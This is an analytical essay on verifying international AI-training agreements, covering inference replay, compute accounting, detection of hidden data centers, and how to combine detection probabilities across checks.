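Restricting network traffic can limit some kinds of hidden work without a replay. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack with the power of 100 H100s needs to receive only about 20 kilobytes of text per second for inference. The fast cables between racks carry around 400 gigabytes per second. Training normally uses these cables to share model updates, so a verifier could remove them and cap the remaining traffic at, say, 100 kilobytes per second. A 10-gigabyte update would then take about 28 hours to leave the rack.

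This checks communication rather than counting operations. A rack could do a great deal of computing while sending very little, and compression reduces how much data training has to send. Full records are also hard to keep. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap between servers handles on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but they would have to handle ten times the traffic and would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data center.

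*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes two ways to account for a machine's full capacity, called proof of work and proof of memory. In both, the verifier first replays a sample of outputs to confirm that the declared model produced them, then estimates how much computing or memory the declared work needed and compares that with what the servers have. Proof of memory has the advantage that a chip's memory size is known, whereas its useful speed depends on the task.

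The verifier can also test memory directly by having the chips fill their memory with random-looking data, then asking for pieces of that data at short notice. A chip that had stored something else would take too long to regenerate the missing piece. But ruling out even a small hidden model takes great precision. A one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each.

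### When honest replays don't match

Replay is only as reliable as the verifier's ability to distinguish a false record from an honest one that replays slightly differently. Chips round numbers after each calculation, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. That order may change with the software, the type of chip, or the number of requests processed together (the batch size). The same model can then give slightly different numbers for the same question, and sometimes a different word.

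*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers generated a model's output again with fixed settings, and more than 98% of tokens (words and word fragments) were identical. If each token had an independent 2% chance of differing, 87% of honest 100-token answers would still contain at least one difference. The verifier would therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and a prover could exploit that tolerance. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the unexplained error in replay prototypes at 1%, which would let 1% of outputs come from an undeclared model without arousing suspicion.

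Even a much smaller error rate can sharply lower the chance of detection calculated earlier. Suppose again that 500 of 1 million records are false and that the verifier replays 1%. On average, the sample contains 5 false records. If 0.1% of honest records fail to match, it also contains about 10 of those. To accuse honest provers no more than 5% of the time, the verifier must find at least 16 mismatches before making an accusation. It would find that many in only about 43% of cases of cheating, even though the sample has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one false record. The verifier can recover much of the difference by investigating each mismatch, provided that the investigation can distinguish false records from honest ones.

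*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that most of this noise is avoidable. Cankaya repeated inference with standard software and got results that were identical in every bit when the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same, even on two different chips of the same model. The only randomness came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Avoiding these routines and recording the batch size, which takes one extra number per step, would turn replay into a pass-or-fail test. Cankaya also built software that predicts the results of several Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the prover's hardware.

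Other teams remove the variation instead of recording its causes. *Vosti* (2026) is an inference system designed to give identical results however it groups requests, at a speed comparable to standard systems when most of the work is generating text. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaced rounded numbers with whole numbers and obtained the same output on two processor families. But commercial services use many shortcuts that complicate a replay. *DiFR* (2025), which verifies inference despite small differences, didn't test speculative decoding, a common method of guessing several tokens ahead to save time.

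These results concern inference. Replaying a large training run exactly is a bigger task because thousands of chips contribute to each update. However, Baker and colleagues cite some training experiments in which random variation was small compared with the differences a false record would produce.

Hardware faults would remain, but they should be rare. Baker and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found up to about 1 memory error per billion hours of operation and a 2015 study that found up to about 30. At the higher rate, 10,000 devices would produce one error roughly every five months. AI chips may have more errors than the devices in those studies, but the verifier can repeat a failed replay, and a random error is unlikely to recur.

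Even a repeated mismatch could come from either a software bug or a false record. Cankaya's system overview recommends measuring the typical causes of false alarms before an agreement starts, and settling in advance how much more the prover must disclose if a mismatch persists. Without such a procedure, a cheating prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

### Is 95% enough?

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that accounting for more than 95% of computation at declared sites would probably be enough to slow training substantially. The argument assumes that a developer may have about 5% of its chips in secret data centers. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of covert weapons stocks had a median error of 15%, and the essay predicts somewhat smaller errors for chips.

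Its other main premise concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. A developer could therefore split a forbidden run, generating attempts on declared chips and updating the model on secret ones. Since the model learns little from most attempts, the declared sites would need to send out only the best few percent. If the account covers more than 95% of the declared chips' work, the developer can divert less than 5% of it, which adds little to what the secret chips could do alone.

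The essay considers two alternatives that could work without such a tight account. One is to wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, before a new version of the model can finish loading through a slow connection. The other is to make replay exact enough that less than 0.01% of the output can carry hidden data. When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards, but a later note added that proof of memory and replay were probably workable. Cankaya's exact replays are a step towards the 0.01% limit.

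The 95% figure depends heavily on the first premise. The next table shows how much of a developer's total computing is available for hidden work, counting both secret chips and the unexplained part of declared ones.

| Declared computing accounted for | 5% of chips in secret sites | 1% of chips in secret sites |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 99% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

If 5% of a developer's chips are secret, accounting for the use of 95% of its declared chips leaves it with about twice as much unverified compute as the secret chips alone provide. If only 1% are secret, the same accounting leaves it with about six times as much as the secret chips provide, and the verifier would have good reason to aim for 99%. Better methods for finding secret sites therefore raise the standard that accounting has to meet. The premise about algorithms may not last either. The essay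 estimates that developers would need at least a year to work around such measures, but this estimate does not cover the case where AI systems can rapidly invent new training methods.

Power measurement doesn't currently account for 95% of declared chips' capacity, since even the most restricted case that Kimpson and colleagues considered left 5.9% unaccounted for. Even at 95%, a developer that declared 950,000 of its 1 million H100-equivalents could divert the work of 47,500 of them. That may be tolerable in a treaty meant to slow the largest training runs, but a treaty meant to catch the use of 5,000 chips would have to account for about 99.5%.

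## Estimating whether hidden data centers exist

Random inspection of declared chips works because a large violation leaves thousands of bad chips on the list, and inspectors need to draw only one of them. A hidden data center is on no list, and all its chips may be in one building. Inspectors could sample locations instead, but their chance of reaching a single hidden site equals the share of the country they search. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so visiting 10,000 random squares, each a kilometer wide, would give them about a 0.1% chance of reaching the site, and a 90% chance would require searching 90% of the country.

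Searchers therefore have to follow clues. Any estimate of their chance of success has to come from tests of how often a sensor detects known sites, from an analogy with another kind of concealment, or from judgment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what satellites, power data, insiders, customs records and bank records could each reveal and ways to evade each of them, but it gives no detection probabilities.

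### What satellite images show

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what this equipment looks like at three sizes, assuming roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
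|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground | 3% of those up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | 3% have central chillers |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall towers beside such a small building would look odd. A site with 1,000 could pass for a supermarket or a hotel. The reasoning for treating the two sizes differently is less clear than the conclusion, since the percentage is 3% for both. The argument depends on the towers being larger than the rooftop units on some small buildings, which the percentages don't show.

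Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detectability falls sharply below that size. If a state does try to hide them, they think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The number of missing chips also limits the size of any hidden site.

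Because the limit depends on heat, more computing fits below it as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one openly built data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and about 23,000 at the second.

It is also easier to recognise a data center in an image than to know which image to look at. Epoch AI starts from news, rumours and existing databases, and says some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of them. Epoch AI also warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The 100 MW figure is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit, and the warning concerns American sites whose owners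 mostly have no treaty to evade.

A verifier could avoid relying on rumours by running software over images of every building in a country, but the software would need a very low false alarm rate. If it examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Drones and aircraft could resolve some of these cases because they take sharper pictures from more angles, but a state can close its airspace to them.

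### How much one classifier test can support

The 10 MW figure is based partly on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for finding data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The note on the smallest describes it as a small university cluster.

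The strength of the result depends on how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't state. If a search finds all *n* sites in a random sample, its detection rate is at least 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for a clean sample of chips.

| Sites tested, all found | Lowest detection rate supported |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
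| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A classifier could score perfectly on a small sample of large sites and still miss a quarter of them overall. The four misses among small sites are weak evidence too. A classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16, and the 95% upper bound on the detection rate is 53%. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range performance drops. The case for 10 MW rests mostly on the cooling equipment, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

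These bounds apply to sites like those in the sample, which were already known. Even 299 successes would not give a detection rate for a site whose owner put the cooling equipment inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis and that concealment needs more study. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests. An exercise in which one team disguises a site and another searches for it would give a more relevant detection rate, and Wasil and colleagues recommend tests of this general kind.

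A state could also keep every site below the limit and train across many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this possibility as one reason to track chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. But using more sites gives searchers more chances to find one. If a state spreads 100,000 H100-equivalents over 20 sites, and each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that searchers find at least one is 64%. If the chance per site is 1%, the total falls to 18%.

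Some violations need so little hardware that estimating whether hidden data centers exist does not help detect them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis finding that about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The paper describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable.

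### Power records

A data center draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. With utility records, a verifier could list the large, steady loads in a country and ask what each one is for. Wasil and colleagues suggest that spies could obtain the records if the state refused to share them.

Many other electrical loads look like a hidden data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (70% confidence interval), which they consider probably too low. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals are also candidates. At 1 MW the candidates include cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets, and at 100 kW the United States alone has millions of comparable electricity customers.

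Koopmanschap and Barten give no measured probability that power records would reveal a hidden data center. The utility's records may also show nothing unusual if a state generates its own electricity off the grid or, as Wasil and colleagues note, puts the data center inside a power plant.

### Insiders and intelligence

People can reveal a site that looks entirely ordinary from outside. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three AI models, and found 287 for GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose each of *k* people involved in a secret project independently has a probability *r* of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is

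$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If each person has a probability *r* of 0.5% of exposing a project, a project with 287 people has a 76% chance of exposure, and one with 50 people has a 22% chance. If *r* is 0.1%, the chance for 287 people is only 25%. These values of *r* are invented, and Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence as unclear. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, which they wouldn't, because a state would choose and watch the whole group with the same care.

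AI may reduce *k*, because a secret project needs fewer people as AI systems take over more research and engineering, although somebody still has to build and maintain the data center. A treaty could try to raise *r* instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards like those of a US securities program that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

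Accusations still need checking because, as Baker points out, satellite images can be ambiguous and documents from a national intelligence agency may be fake. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will produce so much noise and disinformation that human sources will become more important. Inspectors could settle many cases by visiting the suspected building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand such visits anywhere, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so.

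Signals intelligence probably adds little evidence about hidden data centers. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the data center's internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a careful operator can disconnect that network from the outside world. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country.

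### Purchases and shipments

Building a large data center requires chips, network switches and cooling equipment. Customs records might show a country importing more of these than its declared data centers could use, and banks might notice unusual payments. Wasil and colleagues mention shell companies, locally made chips and older chips as ways around such checks.

Smuggling cases show how much can pass through ordinary trade. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a reported $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. It also reports that sellers in China used overseas shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. At one kilowatt per chip, that order would fill a 2.4 MW site, smaller than the largest site Clymer's classifier missed.

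US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They tracked only shipments already under investigation, so the results can't show what share of all diversions the trackers would catch.

### Could a data center hide underwater?

The sea might be an attractive place for a secret data center because water makes it cheap to cool and hides it from cameras. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would draw 150 to 200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, connected to shore by cables. For comparison, the pod Microsoft operated off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kW.

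Existing technology could power and cool an underwater data center, but repairs are a bigger problem. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. On land, technicians can reseat a faulty connector or clean an optical cable. Underwater, the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or have to keep raising pods, so Teague and colleagues think only a well-funded state that valued secrecy over cost would try it.

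They calculate the temperature rise at the surface by spreading the waste heat through the water that flows past:

$$\Delta T=\frac{P}{C\,v\,w\,h}$$

Here *P* is the heat output, *C* is the energy needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree, *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster and *h* is the depth over which the water mixes. With 200 MW, a current of 0.17 meters per second, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, the water warms by about 0.3°C. Natural temperature variation is at least that large, and coastal currents are usually faster, which makes the warming smaller. In a calm lake, a 150 MW site would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, so a violator would avoid still water.

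Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away, mostly within the 22 kilometers of territorial sea where the suspected state controls access. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a verifier would probably need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source.

The best opportunity to detect a hidden underwater data center is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards able to build the data center's pods. This works only if somebody is watching at the time, and a state could finish the work before a treaty began. Frequent repairs might still expose the site later.

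Teague and colleagues conclude that mines, excavated caverns and ordinary industrial buildings are more likely hiding places than sites at sea, because technicians and deliveries can come and go without attracting attention. Their study reduces one worry about hidden sites, but it does not estimate the probability of detecting one at sea or on land.

### Turning clues into a credence

Even without a reliable detection probability, a verifier can ask how much each clue should change its mind. The measure for this is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a clue is under the two possibilities:

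$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{hidden site})}{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{no hidden site})}$$

Multiplying the odds of a hidden site by this ratio gives the new odds. It is Bayes' rule in another form.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a country is hiding a site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. The verifier then receives four clues, whose probabilities are invented for this example.

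| Clue | If there is a hidden site | If there is none | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small building with tall cooling towers and no declared purpose | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| A steady 12 MW load at that building | 60% | 30% | 2 | 47% |
| A shell company's order for switches that could connect thousands of chips | 30% | 10% | 3 | 73% |
| A former contractor's report of AI servers in the building | 10% | 2% | 5 | 93% |

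The contractor's report is the strongest clue, even though it was unlikely to appear whether or not there was a site, because a clue's strength depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The second column, the chance of seeing the clue if there is no hidden site, is usually harder to estimate because it depends on how many innocent explanations there are. In a country full of cryptocurrency mines, the chance of finding an unexplained building with cooling towers might be 40% with or without a hidden site. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the discovery shouldn't change the verifier's credence.

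### Clues that overlap

Multiplying the four ratios gives 120, but this is correct only if each ratio accounts for the clues before it. The 30% for the steady load might be right for buildings in general, but when the verifier checks the power records, it already knows that the building has large cooling towers. Half of all innocent buildings with such towers might run at a steady load, since many are mines or factories. The ratio for the power records would then be 60% to 50%, or 1.2 instead of 2.

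The order for switches may also overlap with another clue. Suppose the verifier learns that the tip about the order came from the same contractor. If the contractor is lying or mistaken about the servers, the tip about the order is probably unreliable too, so it may add almost nothing. If the verifier sets its ratio to 1, the remaining ratios multiply to 4 × 1.2 × 5 = 24, and the credence falls from 93% to 73%.

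A verifier also has to count searches that found nothing, which an intelligence summary listing only positive clues would leave out. For example, it might have checked whether the country's AI engineers had been disappearing from their usual jobs, expecting to see signs of this 50% of the time if there was a hidden site and 10% of the time if there wasn't. Finding no signs has a likelihood ratio of 50% to 90%, or 0.56, which lowers the credence in a hidden site again, to 60%.

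### Searches that find nothing

Suppose instead that the verifier searches the whole country and finds no hidden site. For simplicity, assume that follow-up visits clear every innocent building. The likelihood ratio for an empty search is then 1 − *d*, where *d* is the probability that the search would have found a hidden site if one existed.

If *d* is 90%, an empty search lowers a 10% credence to about 1%. That might be reasonable for a large site that nobody has disguised, but a state breaking a treaty would usually disguise it. Say that 80% of hidden sites are disguised, that the search finds 20% of those, and that it finds 90% of the rest. The overall detection probability is

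$$d=0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.9=34\%$$

and the credence falls only to 6.8%. Nearly all of what remains concerns disguised sites.

Repeating the search may not help much. If the second search has an independent 20% chance of finding each disguised site, another empty result lowers the credence from 6.8% to 5.4%. But the 20% may instead reflect a few badly disguised sites that any search would find, while the rest are underground and the same sensors would miss them every time. In that case, a second empty search lowers the credence only to 6.7%.

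Adding a second detection method helps less than it might appear. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. That assumption is plausible for a data center disguised as a warehouse, but a site in a mine with its own generator could escape both methods. A state that worked to defeat one method would probably consider the other too.

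### When governments start from different priors

The next table applies the same evidence to four starting points. The middle column uses the combined ratio of 24 for the overlapping clues, and the last column uses the search that found nothing, with a 34% detection probability.

| Prior credence in a hidden site | After the four clues | After one empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.7% |
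| 10% | 73% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 91% | 22% |
| 50% | 96% | 40% |

After seeing the same four clues, one government puts the probability of a hidden data center at 20% and another at 96%, because they started at 1% and 50%. The number of missing chips can inform the prior, but turning that number into a probability takes judgment, and even close colleagues differ. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the team behind that proposal, says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

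If the two governments agreed on the likelihoods, their estimates would eventually converge with more evidence, but empty searches do this slowly unless the detection probability is high. A government that starts with 10% credence in a hidden site needs a detection probability of about 53% for one empty search to lower its credence to 5%, and a government that starts at 50% needs about 95%. The search in the example has a detection probability of 34%, which is too low to bring either government down to 5%.

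## Combining separate checks into one figure

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty will probably want one number for the whole regime. The checks on where chips are, what they compute and whether hidden sites exist each produce a number, and how to combine them depends on what they measure. Analysts can often multiply coverage shares, but to combine detection probabilities they must also account for how the violator chooses to cheat.

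### Multiplying shares

Suppose inspectors have located 98.5% of the world's AI chips. According to the essay *Introducing Plan A*, this is the share of existing chips that the authors of that proposal expect to track down. Suppose also that 99% of the located chips are intact, and that the verifier can account for 95% of the work those intact chips did. The share of compute that passes all three checks is

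$$0.985\times0.99\times0.95=0.926$$

or about 92.6%. If the world total is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly 1.5 million fail at least one check.

| Reason for failing | Share of all compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Not located | 1.5% | 303,000 |
| Located but altered | 1.0% | 199,000 |
| Intact, but work not accounted for | 4.9% | 985,000 |

About two thirds of the gap comes from unexplained work. Accounting for 99% of the work instead of 95% would raise the total to 96.5%, while locating every chip would raise it only to about 94%. But the total weights the two gaps equally, even though they are not equally dangerous. A state could run a single project on its unlocated chips all year, unmonitored. The unexplained work is scattered across monitored buildings, so a violator would have to combine it without being noticed.

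The multiplication is valid only if each percentage applies to the chips that passed the previous check. If the 99% and the 95% both applied to all located chips, the answer would lie between 92.6% and 93.6%, depending on how many of the altered chips also did the unexplained work. The units must also match, so the share of chips located can't be multiplied by the share of computing power accounted for unless the missing chips are about as powerful as the rest.

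If each of the three shares were a lower bound with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound was wrong could be as high as 15%. Their product would then be a lower bound with only 85% confidence, and raising that to 95% would require about 98.3% confidence in each bound. In practice, only the share of intact chips would come from a random sample. The other two depend on estimates of the world total and of how efficiently the chips ran, so the product has no statistical confidence level.

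Even a correctly calculated product of shares is not a detection probability. Harack and colleagues consider a perfect system that covers 80% of a prover's hardware, and say that how much the other 20% should concern a verifier depends on the political reasons for the agreement. The system would catch 80% of violations spread randomly across the hardware, but none if the state knew which 20% was uncovered and confined its violations to it. A reply under *Additional research for Plan A* similarly describes a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for covert compute as "before accounting for detection".

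### The weakest path

Baker and colleagues identify four ways a prover can break the rules. It can misreport what its chips did, report forbidden work truthfully and hope nobody notices, do unreported work in a known data center, or use a hidden one. Only one of these has to work, and a rational violator will choose the one with the lowest chance of detection, so the regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is about equal to its chance of detecting that one.

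Suppose the checks detect false reports with 95% probability, unreported work at known sites with 90%, and a hidden data center with 60%. The regime's overall detection probability is then about 60%, because a violator can choose the path least likely to be detected. The average of the three, 82%, would be right only if violators chose a path at random. Multiplying the three chances of a miss and subtracting the result from 1 gives 99.8% (1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40), but this would be right only if a violator had to get past all three sets of checks. That mistake is easy to make because the same calculation is often reasonable for several checks on a single path.

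Spending on the stronger paths does not improve the overall figure. Raising detection of false reports from 95% to 99% leaves it at 60%, while raising detection of hidden sites from 60% to 85% brings it to 85%.

Baker and colleagues mention two exceptions, the first of which concerns time. A hidden data center might take years to build, but a violator could start unreported work at a known site almost immediately. A state in a hurry might accept the 90% risk, so 60% would then understate the regime's strength.

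The other exception is a violation split into smaller ones on several paths, which Baker and colleagues say could be either easier or harder to detect. If detection falls with size as it does in random sampling, and the paths are independent, dividing the violation equally among the three paths gives

$$1-(0.05\times0.10\times0.40)^{1/3}=87\%$$

so the violator would do better to stay with the hidden site. Splitting becomes attractive when checks ignore anything small. If the checks on each path overlook violations below 5,000 chips, a state can use 4,000 on each of the three and run 12,000 chips undetected. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the thresholds to leave a margin, for example by halving them when there are two paths. With four paths, each threshold would be a quarter of the total, and random inspections would need samples about four times as large.

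The weakest-path argument also assumes that the violator knows which path is weakest. If it had to guess, its chance of being caught would be the 82% average, which is one reason to keep some checks secret. The verifier's uncertainty, by contrast, lowers the expected chance of detection. Suppose the verifier estimates 80% for each of three paths, but each true value is independently equally likely to be 70% or 90%. A violator who had secretly practised on copies of the equipment would find at least one path at 70% seven times out of eight. The regime's expected detection probability would then be 72.5% instead of 80%.

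### Several checks on one path

If two checks each have a 70% chance of detecting the same violation and are independent, both miss it 9% of the time, so together they detect it with 91% probability. If they are fully dependent, one misses exactly when the other does, and the second check adds nothing to the 70%. For cases in between, with two checks of equal detection probability *d*, the combined probability is

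$$P=1-\left[(1-d)^2+\rho\,d(1-d)\right]$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two results, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for fully dependent ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives 80.5%.

Harack and colleagues give an example of two mechanisms, one that a violator has a 20% chance of getting around and one with a 5% chance. If the mechanisms are fully independent, the chance of getting around both is 1%. If anyone who could get around the stronger mechanism could also get around the weaker one, the chance is 5%.

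A measure that protects another check is a separate case. For instance, a verifier might monitor chips from the factory onwards to make it harder for anyone to tamper with their security features. This monitoring makes the chips' own reports more reliable, so its benefit should be included in the detection probability for those reports. Counting it again as a second check would make the combined figure too high, unless the monitoring could also detect the violation by itself.

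### Are the six layers independent?

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, meaning that each could in principle verify compliance alone and that they have different weaknesses. Statistical independence is a stronger condition, which requires that when one layer misses a violation, another is no more likely to miss it too.

Six independent layers that each detect a violation 50% of the time would together detect 98.4% of violations. But if there is a 20% chance that the violator can evade all six, and each layer independently detects 62.5% of the remaining violations, the six together detect only about 80%, even though each layer still has a 50% detection rate overall. Adding more layers with the same vulnerability could not raise the combined rate above 80%.

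If a state confines the violation to a small, loyal group, that single decision weakens every layer that relies on people, which is three of the six.

The technical layers also overlap. Before relying on proposed chips that refuse to run forbidden work, the verifier would have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with help from satellites and human sources. Baker and colleagues therefore consider such chips only a partial backup for other ways of ruling out hidden sites. They also think that network taps far from the chips might serve better as a supplement to replaying work than as an independent guarantee, because these taps capture only part of the traffic. If the verifier analyses data from taps and power sensors on the same trusted computers, a flaw in those computers could defeat both layers. If developers learned to train models on thousands of scattered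 consumer devices, all three technical layers would lose much of their value at once.

Some dependence between layers helps the verifier. A state that tampers with chips to defeat the technical layers needs more accomplices, which gives the layers based on people more chances to expose it. A person with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals. In such cases, assuming independence would make the combined figure too low.

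Testing the checks together would provide better evidence than arguments about their design. Suppose a team stages 100 violations and each of two checks misses 30. If the checks fail independently, about nine violations should get past both, for a combined detection rate of about 91%. If 25 get past both, the rate is 75%. Either result would apply only to the tactics the team tried.

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and adversarial tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that mechanisms with individual gaps could together form an effective regime, but leaves open how to combine them for ambitious goals. Until the checks have been tested together, a verifier could give a range, such as 70–91% for the two checks above. It could also treat the three technical layers as one check and the three based on people as another. If each group has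 a 50% detection probability and the two groups are independent, the combined probability is 75%, compared with 98.4% for six independent layers at 50% each.

### Detection over several years

A violation that continues for years gives the verifier more chances to find it. If the chance of detection is 30% a year and the years are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. But the years may not be independent, because the same sensors may miss the same hidden site every year. The next table compares independent years with two less favourable cases. In one, half of violations are undetectable and the verifier has a 60% chance of finding each of the others in any year. In the other, a violation missed in the first year is never found.

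| Years | Independent | Half undetectable | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 30% |

All three cases look the same in the first year, so one year of tests cannot show which five-year figure is right.

Even if the overall chance of detection is 83%, detection may come too late. If the chance of detection in each year is independent of the others, a violator has a 70% chance of remaining undetected for the first year and a 49% chance for the first two. The relevant period is the time the violation needs, plus any time afterwards in which the other parties could still respond.

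Baker and colleagues estimate that most mechanisms could work several times faster if the verifier collected and checked declarations more often, with costs rising roughly in proportion. Doing five years' worth of checks in one year would therefore cost about five times as much. The chance of detection within that year would reach 83% only if the extra checks were independent. Checking the same records again with a method that misses the same things would add little. Past some point, faster checking also stops helping, because the parties still need days to ask for explanations and decide what to do.

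### Accumulated false alarms

Adding checks raises the false alarm rate as well as the detection probability if the verifier acts on any single alarm. Suppose two independent checks each have a 70% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate. Acting on either alarm detects 91% of violations but raises the false alarm rate to 9.8%. Waiting for both alarms lowers the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but detection falls to 49%.

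A treaty would involve far more than two checks. A thousand checks, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would produce ten false alarms on average even if every party complied. To keep the chance of any false alarm down to 5%, the verifier would have to reduce the rate for each check from 1% to about 0.005%.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm threshold, but this also makes real violations easier to miss. For example, a power sensor with normally distributed errors might have a threshold that gives 1% false alarms and 90% detection. Raising the threshold until false alarms fall to 0.005% cuts detection to about 39%. A violation that affects many sensors would probably still be noticed, since at least one of five independent sensors would detect it 92% of the time. A violation that affects only one sensor would more likely escape detection, so high thresholds favour violators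 who can keep the evidence in one place.

### Malfunction or cheating

The verifier could instead keep the lower threshold and investigate every alarm, but the number of alarms is a poor guide to whether anyone is cheating. Suppose compliant behaviour produces ten alarms a year on average, cheating adds one more, and the alarms all look alike. A verifier that thinks cheating is 10% likely and then sees eleven alarms in a year should raise that estimate only to about 10.4%. A violator could exploit this by maintaining its equipment badly, so that malfunctions become routine and a real violation looks like another malfunction.

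Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly costly responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the prover's clusters. Because investigations also take the prover time and money, an honest prover has a reason to keep its equipment working. The parties could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a state from building up a large violation out of many small, deniable ones.

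Finding that someone cheated does not establish who was responsible. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might mislead the cloud company whose chips it rents. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should normally notice them before a foreign verifier does. A failure to report would then suggest that they were involved, although a regulator could also fail to report a violation through incompetence.

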